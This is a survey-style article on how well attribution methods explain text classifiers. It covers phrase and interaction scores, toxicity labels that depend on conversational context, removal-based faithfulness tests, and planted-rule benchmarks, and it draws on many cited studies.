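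The estimate of the second term becomes noisier as the number of features and the size of the groups increase, so Thies and colleagues recommend the term mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Most reviews are longer, so one would normally use the trees alone for them. In these tests, "error" means the distance from the exact value of a chosen interaction index. The 2026 method therefore reduces the computation needed to approximate that value, but the reader still has to interpret the same kind of score.

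### Scoring phrases and sentences

A simpler remedy is to score several words as one unit. "Not bad" then gets a score of 1, which correctly presents it as mild praise. The explanation also has fewer parts and takes fewer runs of the classifier to compute. But the reader no longer sees how the words within a unit work together, and still can't see how units affect each other.

Medical notes show why scoring groups of words is attractive. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) argue that word scores break up terms such as "chronic kidney disease". They trained a classifier on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. When they collected the top ten tokens from LIME explanations of 20 summaries, the most frequent ones included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Filtering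 these out brought words like "pain" and "cystoscopy" to the top, but removing "no" loses the negation in phrases such as "no fever".

Miok and colleagues' clearest quantitative result comes from masking words in a realistic note they wrote. Of 500 copies with words missing, 86 still received a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. In one of these, "chronic kidney disease" had become "chronic disease" and "type 2 diabetes" had become "type diabetes". SPEX and the tree-based methods also learn from texts with words masked at random, so they share this weakness. Removing whole phrases or sentences would at least avoid such fragments. However, Miok and colleagues did not test a phrase-based explanation or count how often LIME split medical terms.

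In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared SHAP scores for words with SHAP scores for whole sentences. They trained BERT twice on film reviews, with different starting values. The same quarter of sentences scored highest for both models in 53% of reviews, but the same quarter of words never did. Part of the difference arises because a review has fewer sentences than words, and a review of eight sentences has only 28 possible top pairs. On Wikipedia articles, word scores were more stable than sentence scores.

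The researchers then asked people to decide for themselves whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional or neutral in tone. People saw the texts with or without highlights.

| Correct labels | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% | 61% | 65% |

People were more accurate with sentence highlights than with word highlights on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people were most accurate without highlights. Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentence highlights are significantly easier for people to use, but these accuracy figures don't support a claim that strong.

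In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a tool that lets users choose which words to score together. Ten participants divided texts into groups of words, and the tool computed a Shapley value for each group. Four experts then compared these explanations with those of two automatic methods. They preferred the explanations based on human groupings in 64% of comparisons and those of the automatic methods in 28% and 8%. The experts saw only ten sets of explanations, and their preferences measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

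In the paper's main example, a language model advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer doesn't want raw meat. A user first scored whole sentences and then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish". The tool's fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score is based on how quickly the prediction changes as high-scoring groups are removed or added. Boyle and colleagues say that the user confirmed the model's reasoning this way. But the text never states that tartare is raw, and each phrase has its own score, so the explanation cannot show whether the model connected the dish with the customer's dislike of raw meat.

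### What a group score leaves unsaid

An interaction score could show whether the model used the two phrases together, but not how. Interaction methods quantify an interaction's strength and sign, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026). Pairs of words with the same interaction sign can combine in quite different ways, as these invented sentiment scores show.

| Pair | First word alone | Second word alone | Both | Interaction |
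|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| painfully, funny | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dreadful, terrible | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Two words can have a positive interaction because one reverses the other, as in "not bad", strengthens it, as in "painfully funny", or adds nothing to it, as with "dreadful" and "terrible". Janizek and colleagues found the last two kinds in DistilBERT, including positive interactions between negative adjectives that described the same film. A reader who sees a positive interaction score for "dreadful" and "terrible" could easily take it for praise. Showing the scores for each word alone and for both together would prevent this mistake but make the explanation longer.

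These explanations are too long for anyone to read in full. SPEX returned an average of 370 coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words and about 82 for the longest reviews, while ProxySPEX needed about 200 to keep its accuracy. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow. A developer can look at the few largest coefficients or search for a particular pair of words, but the researchers measured the accuracy of the complete explanation, not of these parts.

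Even a short list needs interpretation. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley heads away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. One group of words that pushed it towards this answer contained both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people. That is a reasonable guess, but they based it on their knowledge of the puzzle, not on the four words.

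Group scores have the same limit when meaning is implied. In "I checked my watch twice before the titles had finished", a high score for "checked", "watch" and "titles" as a group would be better evidence that the classifier had combined the words than three separate scores would be. It would not show that the classifier had inferred boredom, because it could have learned the combination from similar complaints. "The waiter was friendly and the parking was easy" may imply criticism of the food by not mentioning it, but there are no words about the food to include in a group.

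## What if the deciding context lies outside the text?

"Great argument!" usually expresses approval. But on a Wikipedia discussion page, someone posted it in reply to a comment containing the words "you're inherently stupid", so it may well be sarcastic. An explanation that highlights words in the reply can only mark "great" and "argument". Scoring them separately or as a pair makes no difference, because the insult is in another message.

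### How often the earlier message changes the label

Before *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020), nobody had published even basic figures on how often context changes whether a comment is judged toxic. The researchers showed 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

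The researchers then trained classifiers on a larger collection and found no evidence that giving them the previous comment helped. BERT scored 75.9% without it and 73.3% with it, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. But only 151 of the 10,000 comments that people had labelled in context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments, too few to reveal anything but a large improvement.

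A follow-up a year later explained the result by the rarity of posts that depend on context. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, the source of the Toxic Spans data. Earlier raters had judged each post alone, and five new raters judged it together with the previous post. The difference between the two groups measures how much a post depends on context:

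$$\delta = s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{in context}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of raters who called the post toxic. For one post that asked whether the other person was revealing "innate bigotry and racism", $s$ fell from 70% to 0% once raters saw the complaint about immigrants it was replying to. Such cases were rare, and 94.7% of posts kept the same yes-or-no label.

Xenos and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, with and without the previous post. Adding it made no visible difference over all posts, but it reduced the error on posts whose ratings had shifted by at least 0.2. This fits the explanation that context-dependent posts are too few to noticeably change the average. However, most of the posts with shifted ratings had been rated less toxic in context, so any extra text that lowered Perspective's score would also have reduced the error.

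The two studies found opposite effects. Context raised the share of comments rated toxic in the first and lowered it in the second, although the second paper calls the findings consistent. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that on nearly the same Civil Comments posts, raters who saw the previous post called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Some of that drop may come from having different raters. Neither study compared two groups who both lacked the context, so the figure of about 5% mixes the effect of context with ordinary disagreement between raters.

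### What classifiers do with the earlier message

Later results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarizes studies in which generic context had no effect or did harm, and others in which article titles or earlier comments raised F1 scores by 2 to 6 points. The kind of context seems to matter. *Context Matters* (2025), which studied abusive replies on Twitter, found that features of what people posted helped classifiers more than features of their accounts.

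In November 2026 the gain from adding context was still small. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four language models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments. Each model labelled a reply as hateful or not, constructive or not, and agreeing or disagreeing with the comment before it. The best model had an average F1 score of 82.0% with both comments and 81.6% with only the reply. Its score for hate was 0.86 in both cases.

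The result for agreement is more surprising. Agreement is defined in relation to an earlier comment, yet the best model scored 0.71 without that comment and 0.72 with it. Replies evidently contain strong clues of their own, perhaps openings such as "exactly" or "no". A classifier can learn these clues and largely ignore the earlier comment even when it is in the input. If it does, a highlight that leaves the earlier comment unmarked is faithful to the classifier, even if it looks odd to a reader who knows what agreement means.

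Current large language models use the previous comment, but differently from people. Yue and Vance measured how much more often a comment is rated toxic after a toxic comment than after a harmless one. For human raters, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when they could see the previous comment. For all seven language models in the study, including the previous comment lowered the ratio.

### ToxiREX: recording what a comment implies in its thread

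A label shows that context changed someone's judgement, but not what the comment meant in that context. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) introduces a dataset that also records the meaning. It consists of Reddit threads in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch about events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Each thread is a chain of about five comments, each replying to the one before. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled about 125,000 comments for training.

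For the test set of just under 3,000 comments, three people labelled each comment after reading the chain. The paper's abstract describes them as native speakers, but the three who labelled the English comments had other first languages. GPT-4o selected the threads, keeping the roughly 10% it classified as toxic, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common such comments are.

The annotators followed a schema that separates what a comment implies from people's attitudes towards that implication. The first part is a proposition that a subject, usually a person or group, is in some situation, has some quality or behaves in some way. The annotators also recorded whether this is positive or negative, whether it concerns the past, present or future, and whether the comment compares the subject with someone else. For the second part, they recorded how far the comment's author believes the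 proposition, wants it to be true or takes responsibility for it, and what the general public and an expert would think of it.

Attitudes can decide whether a proposition is toxic. "Something bad will happen to this group" is a threat if the author intends to bring it about, but could be a warning if the author fears it. "Japanese people have higher IQ", one of the paper's examples, attributes a positive quality to a group, and the schema counts it as toxic only if an expert would reject it. Highlighting "higher IQ" would show neither the expert's opinion nor its role in the label.

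One thread concerns Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user objects to their protesting in a country that isn't theirs, and another compares that view to staying silent about a rape in someone else's house. The first user answers that rape is universally accepted as a crime, whereas "The other is cultural imperialism". The annotators recorded that this answer implies Ukrainians behave badly, which the user believes but does not want to be true. The answer itself never mentions Ukrainians, who appear only earlier in the thread.

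Annotators also marked up to three spans: the words for the subject, for anyone compared with it, and for what the comment says about the subject. They could choose words from the comment or "None". In the comment about imperialism, they could mark "cultural imperialism" but had no word for the Ukrainians. The proposition supplies this missing subject. By contrast, an empty answer in the Toxic Spans data does not show whether raters inferred anything, or what they inferred.

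### How well models recover the implication

Schouten and colleagues tested GPT-4o without labelled examples. They also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model they trained on GPT-4o's labels. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the six languages. "Guessing" means choosing labels at random in proportion to their frequency.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment potentially toxic? | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
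| Does it have a toxic implication? | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| What kind of thing does it imply? | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the last row, a missed implication counts as a wrong answer. On comments where GPT-4o did find an implication, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.36 for guessing. It was therefore better at detecting that a comment was toxic than at identifying what the comment implied.

GPT-4o's spans matched the human ones poorly. For the words that convey what the comment says about the subject, overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across languages, with 1 meaning identical choices. The researchers also compared whole propositions for 47 English comments. GPT-4o matched at least one annotator exactly or nearly in 23 cases, found no implication in 14 and gave a different proposition in 10. In many of the remaining cases, its free-text description still agreed with an annotator, so some errors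 came from filling in the schema.

Both models always received the whole chain of comments, so these results do not show how much the earlier comments helped, or whether the models used them at all.

### When annotators disagree

Human agreement was modest too, with an average kappa of 0.42 for whether a comment was potentially toxic and lower values for most questions about the implication. To find out why, the annotators reviewed their answers for the same 47 English comments and sorted each disagreement by cause, such as a mistake, two correct answers, or a different but reasonable reading.

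The writer of one comment wondered whether the earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment for President Erdogan's abandonment of secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had been harmed, and another recorded that Erdogan had behaved badly. The annotators accepted both answers because the comment implies both. As with the LiTEx explanations, one person's answer would be a poor standard for judging a classifier's explanation.

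Before the review, all three annotators gave the same answer in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Agreement on the complete proposition was much lower, rising from 4% to 43%. Most of the remaining differences were reasonable alternative readings. The annotators judged their own disagreements, which may have made them generous, and 47 comments is a small sample.

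### When the classifier never saw the context

If a classifier takes only the post as input, its score is a function $f(x)$ of the post $x$. "Great argument!" therefore gets the same score after an insult as after a proof, and any method that computes a highlight from $f$ gives the same highlight, apart from random variation. Any explanation that attributes the score to the earlier message is false, because that message was not part of the classifier's input.

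A note listing the text the classifier received would help here, but a better attribution method would not. Without the note, a moderator who can see the whole thread may assume that the classifier received it too.

Some posts show by themselves that their meaning depends on context. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict $\delta$ from the post alone. When they used it to pick out posts that context would make clearly less toxic, it scored about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the previous post to its input did not improve it. The researchers suggest that a reply like "NO!!" is enough to show that its meaning depends on an earlier message. They propose using such a model to tell moderators when to read the previous post. The same warning could appear beside a highlight.

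### When the context was in the input

A classifier that reads the earlier message can be explained with a highlight that covers both messages. Whether the highlight points to the right one is a separate question, and the best evidence here comes from question answering. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* compares four methods on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to answer factual questions, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, under four conditions:

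- One passage contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by placing the club in Ankara.
- One passage is irrelevant but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as the location of a wrestling company.
- Two passages contradict the model's knowledge and each other.
- One passage is irrelevant and another contradicts the model's knowledge.

Because the candidate answers differ, the model's answer shows whether it came from memory or from a passage, and which passage. A good highlight should show the same thing.

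Three of the methods are familiar: replacing one token at a time, integrated gradients and attention weights. The fourth, MechLight, was new. A language model contains many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. MechLight finds the head that most increases the chosen answer's score relative to its rival's, then highlights the tokens that head attends to.

The researchers first asked how well the five highest scores in a passage predicted whether the model had used the passage or its memory. They expressed the result as the share of uncertainty removed:

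$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the source of the answer, $X$ is the list of scores, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the source, and $I(Y;X)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the scores remove. They also computed a rank score, which is the average of 1 divided by the answer word's rank among the tokens. It is 1 if the word always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. The table gives typical results across models and datasets.

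| Method | Uncertainty removed, one contradicting passage | Rank score, one contradicting passage | Rank score, two contradicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing tokens | 19.8% | 0.175 | – |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention weights | about 9% | 0.147 | 0.162 |

Even the best method left about 80% of the uncertainty about the source unresolved. Integrated gradients did poorly at identifying the source but did nearly as well as MechLight at finding the answer word, so the paper's conclusion that they have no value for showing context use is too strong.

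With two long passages, every method had a position bias. Integrated gradients and token replacement favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages. Since all four explained the same models, the models' preferences cannot account for both biases. Accuracy also fell as passages became longer.

Highlights that missed a copied answer word failed in two ways besides favouring words in the question. With short passages, the highest scores often went to punctuation, very common words or stock openings such as "Fact:". With longer passages, the highest scores went to names and descriptions near the answer.

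Integrated gradients and attention weights had scored well on removal tests, but Sun concludes that highlights can do so and still be poor indicators of context use. A good removal score therefore doesn't reliably show a moderator whether a classifier took the earlier message into account.

A reply's classification may be harder to explain than the answers to these questions. In question answering, the model copies a word from the passage, so there is a correct word to highlight. But the insult before "Great argument!" changes how one reads "great", and one score per word cannot express that interaction between the two messages. If the position biases carry over, the choice of method could also decide whether the earlier message or the reply appears more important.

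### The same words under different rules

A label also depends on the rule that defines it. Xenos and colleagues give the example of an actor in a play about a murder, who can say things on stage that might be illegal elsewhere. Online, the rule is usually a definition given to annotators or a forum's moderation policy, and the post being classified does not contain it.

Dencker and colleagues instructed their annotators not to count merely accusing someone of being hateful as hate. The comment "You are a racist" would therefore not count as hate by itself, but a forum that bans personal attacks might well remove it. Both labels are right under their own rules. A classifier trained on the forum's decisions would probably give "racist" a high score, while one trained on the annotators' labels might give it almost none. Neither highlight would show the reader that the difference comes from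 the rule.

Small changes in the wording of the annotation question also matter. The ToxiREX annotators were asked whether a comment *might* seem toxic to someone, and they said yes for between a third and just over half of the comments, depending on the language. Schouten and colleagues cite this broad question and the selection of toxic threads as reasons for the high share.

Their schema can keep the rule separate from the description. The claim about Japanese people and IQ would break a rule against false claims of group superiority, but not a rule that bans only threats. The proposition and the attitudes stay the same under both rules. An explanation in this form could state what the comment implies, then name the condition in the rule that the comment meets. If the rule changed, only the second part would need revision.

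With a large language model, a developer can put the rule in the prompt, where an explanation can highlight it, but the model may still not follow it. Yue and Vance found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". When they asked it specifically about personal attacks on Wikipedia, it still wrongly flagged comments with "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than comments without it.

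They also told the model that addressing someone is not in itself toxic. Replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often, so the bias makes toxicity appear to rise with depth. The added instruction made this false rise about a fifth larger. A highlight on the instruction could have been faithful, since the instruction did change the model's output, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean the model was following the rule.

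## How can one tell what has failed?

A puzzling explanation may come from a fault in the classifier, a fault in the attribution method or a misreading by the reader. To find out which, one can run the classifier on altered texts, or plant a rule in its training data and check whether the attribution method highlights the words the rule depends on.

### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

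The two standard removal tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label, $r$ the highlighted words, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

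A high comprehensiveness score means that the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score means that it keeps its confidence when only those words remain. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. When a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues compute both scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

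The two tests can favour different highlights. With the invented scores for "not bad", the sigmoid function gives a 73% probability of "positive" for the whole phrase, 27% for "bad" alone, and 50% for "not" alone or for an empty text.

| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| bad | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| not, bad | 0.23 | 0 |

Highlighting both words of "not bad", as most readers would, scores higher on sufficiency. Highlighting only "not" splits the negation but scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting "not" leaves "bad", which counts against the label.

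Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common tests. Their third test, infidelity, asks how well the word scores $\phi$ predict the change in the classifier's score $s$ after a random change $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

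They conclude that choosing a test means deciding what the explanation was meant to show, and that the choice must be justified by the setting. A rationale is meant to be enough for the label, so sufficiency is a suitable test. Someone who wants to know which words the classifier could not do without needs to test comprehensiveness.

The two scores are more useful when read together. If a highlight marks only "dreadful" in "a dreadful, terrible film", both scores may be low, because the word is enough for the label but the classifier doesn't need it. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, also takes this pattern to mean that the model could have reached the label from other cues.

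DeYoung and colleagues also found that the highlights people would choose do not always do best on tests of whether the model relied on them. On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with the human rationales, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13, with 0.06 for random words). On the two-sentence inference task, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.49 for random words.

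### Texts unlike anything in training

Removal tests face the same objection as leave-one-out, that the classifier may react to the broken sentence as well as to the missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) refine this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that deleting the words does cause the fall in a particular trained classifier's confidence, but that the size of the fall can depend on chance details of training that readers don't expect an explanation to reflect.

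In one hypothetical example, a sentiment classifier is trained on single words. An explanation method replaces a word with a mask token and records the change in the classifier's output. The classifier never saw the mask token in training, so its output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights. Every explanation subtracts this arbitrary output from the output for the original word.

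Their remedy is to train on fragments too, by adding a second copy of each training text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. For classifiers without this training, they recommend replacing the removed words with mask tokens or blocking attention to them. Averaging over BERT's guesses for the missing words, the idea behind input marginalization, often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the better of these two methods.

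Training on fragments also changed the test results. One of their methods tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. On sentence pairs, it found sets that made an ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the full text did (a sufficiency of −1.5 points). For a classifier trained on fragments, the best sets lowered confidence by 15.4 points. The ordinary classifier had apparently been overconfident on odd fragments. Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons with the same number of model runs, so a good sufficiency score may only be the result of searching for one.

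This remedy has a drawback when words depend on each other. If a training copy of "not bad" loses "not" but keeps its label, the classifier learns that "bad" is positive. The results also describe the newly trained classifier, which may behave differently from the one already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness, so deletion-based highlights of ordinary classifiers do not count as faithful under that definition.

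*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses a milder option alongside the standard tests. It blanks out random parts of each token's embedding, and the amount depends on the token's importance. The text keeps its length, but the altered embeddings still don't correspond to any words.

Unnatural inputs also make it possible to raise an explanation's score without improving the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognizes cut-down texts, so that the system can treat them differently from complete ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2.

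### Replacing words with fluent text

One can also avoid fragments altogether instead of training the classifier on them. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's regression but uses a large language model to fill the gaps left by removed words. Each of the 20 altered copies keeps some words unchanged and replaces the rest. The replacements are meant to preserve the predicted label in half of the copies and to push the text towards another label in the other half. If "bad" is removed from "The movie was bad", the model might fill the gap with "dull" in the first case and "superb" in the second.

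The researchers explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 50 texts from each of three datasets and compared the word scores with human rationales. In the table, a value of 1 means that every word people marked scored above every word they left unmarked, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
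| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three tasks, but these scores measure plausibility. The sample also contains only texts that the classifier labelled correctly, so it cannot be used to test whether the method helps with errors. LIME's score of 0.255 on grammar is also suspicious. Uninformative fragments should push the score towards 0.5, but 0.255 means that LIME tended to rank the human-marked words near the bottom. Something other than noise must have affected this score, and the reported 135% improvement over LIME on grammar depends on it.

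A more basic worry is that the explanation can reflect which words the language model treats as important, since the model chooses replacements to produce a given label. When Mihaila and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sentiment result fell from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier and the reviews were the same.

Fluent replacements are still useful for implied meaning because they can change a whole phrase at once. Replacing "checked my watch" with "held my breath" changes what the sentence implies, while deleting "watch" only makes the sentence ungrammatical.

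### Planting a known rule

Removal tests never reveal the correct highlight. Bastings and colleagues get around this by teaching the classifier a rule of their own. They add new tokens to the vocabulary, such as #0 and #1, and use three kinds of rule:

- **Single token.** A text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 decide the label only if a third special token is also present.
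- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

To plant a rule, the researchers copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label as the rule requires. The new texts make the dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, they also insert one token of the pair into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so the classifier has to learn the combination.

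Two checks establish that the classifier uses the rule. Its accuracy on a separate set of planted texts was at least 99.7%, and a classifier trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than chance. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the planted tokens must be the most important ones. Learning a rule lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

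The researchers then score each attribution method in two ways. Let $D$ be the set of planted texts, $G(x)$ the $k$ planted tokens in text $x$, and $T_k(x)$ the $k$ tokens that the method ranks highest:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k} \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max_{i \in G(x)}\operatorname{rank}(i)$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the other rules. Mean rank measures how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. The next table gives precision averaged over two film-review datasets and one toxic-comment dataset, with a strong setting for each method.

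| Classifier | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent network | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
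| Recurrent network | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Most methods get worse when a token's effect depends on another token. When a rule involves only one token, LIME finds it almost every time, but it misses about a quarter of the tokens in the two rules that involve more than one. A developer who tested LIME only on single-token rules would trust it too much.

The best method also depends on the classifier. Context hardly worsens the results of gradient length for BERT, but for the recurrent network the method's precision is close to 0.5, about what it would get by finding one token of each pair. On toxic comments, its mean rank for the token in context was 2 with BERT, a perfect score, and 26 with the recurrent network. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. All these figures come from one training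 run per setting, and retraining can change the highlights.

Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect precision only means that both tokens are at the top of the list, not that the highlight shows their interaction. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) adds that such planted tokens are extreme cases. They decide the label whenever the rule applies, while a real cue, such as an actor's name, might only make a label somewhat more likely.

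Researchers cannot use the protocol to plant an implied meaning. Suppose the rule is "negative if the writer was bored". If every planted text mentions a watch, the classifier can learn the word "watch" instead of inferring boredom. If the texts vary, with one writer counting ceiling tiles and another envying people near the exit, there is no fixed set of tokens that a correct highlight must contain. Even perfect accuracy would not show which words the classifier used or whether it had inferred boredom.

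Bastings and colleagues chose rules about words for a similar reason, because highlighted words have to be able to show the rule. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) plants rules about style and concepts, with adjustable strength, which can reveal what a classifier learns. But a style runs through the whole text, so there are no correct scores for individual words to check an explanation against. *GECOBench* (2024) notes the same problem in a question-answering benchmark, where the answer depends on a stretch of context.

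### What the tests can miss

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. It measured the sufficiency of human rationales, meaning how close a model's probability from the rationale alone is to its probability from the full text, in six datasets with four language models. The models usually classified correctly the texts where the probability fell most without the surrounding words, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In models trained to attend to the rationales, accuracy differed by up to 75 percentage points between the top and bottom tenths of texts ranked by sufficiency, though this gap almost vanished for ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT.

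Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The researchers used the probability of the correct label. With two labels, that probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, which means the model was right. Still, their new name for the measure, "contextual impact", fits. When a label depends on context, a large fall shows that the words outside the rationale mattered, even though the human rationale may be sensible.

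The other study looked for biases in the attribution methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many texts the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear in any position. The researchers measured the distance from this even spread, where 0 means no bias. On sequences of commas and full stops, a plain gradient method scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it was strongly biased toward the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16, but in ModernBERT it was biased toward full stops over commas.

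Such a preference may do little harm when a text contains a strong cue, as in the planted-rule tests. It is more worrying when a text has no obvious cue, because the method still has to rank some token first. In a second experiment, on texts with and without causal statements, the methods picked more function words and punctuation when there was no causal statement.

Removal tests did not expose the position bias. On sequences of assorted punctuation marks, both removal scores were close to 0 for all six methods, because no token affected the prediction much. Comparing the methods was more informative. In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the method whose top tokens differed most in position from the other methods' also had the strongest position bias. This is partly expected, because a method that favours one position will stand out from methods that don't.

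### Diagnosing one ironic review

Suppose a classifier gives this review a 93% probability of being positive: "A gripping play. I looked at my watch nine times before the interval." LIME and gradient length both rank "gripping" first, while integrated gradients ranks "watch" first. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The first step is to change the implied fact by writing a version that sincerely praises the play in nearly the same words. A control changes the wording but keeps the implication. For the second step, both texts also go through the classifier with an earlier message in front of them.

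| Second sentence of the review | Alone | After "Was it as slow as people say?" |
|---|---|---|
| I looked at my watch nine times before the interval. | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| I looked at my watch for the first time at the interval. | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| I looked at my watch ten times before the interval. | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The ironic and sincere versions get almost the same score, so the classifier seems to have ignored the implied boredom. Their log odds, 2.6 and 2.8, are also close, so the similar scores are not just an effect of the sigmoid flattening. One pair of sentences could mislead, so a tester should repeat the test with other signs of boredom, such as yawning or counting the lights.

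**Add or remove context.** Adding the earlier message lowers the scores of both the ironic and the sincere review by 0.12. The classifier probably reacted to the word "slow" without using the context to distinguish the two reviews. *CLASH* (2026) uses a similar design to study sarcasm in speech. It tests each utterance with and without the preceding dialogue, and keeps the dialogue identical while varying the speech. If the classifier's original input had included an earlier message, the tester would remove it and make the same comparison.

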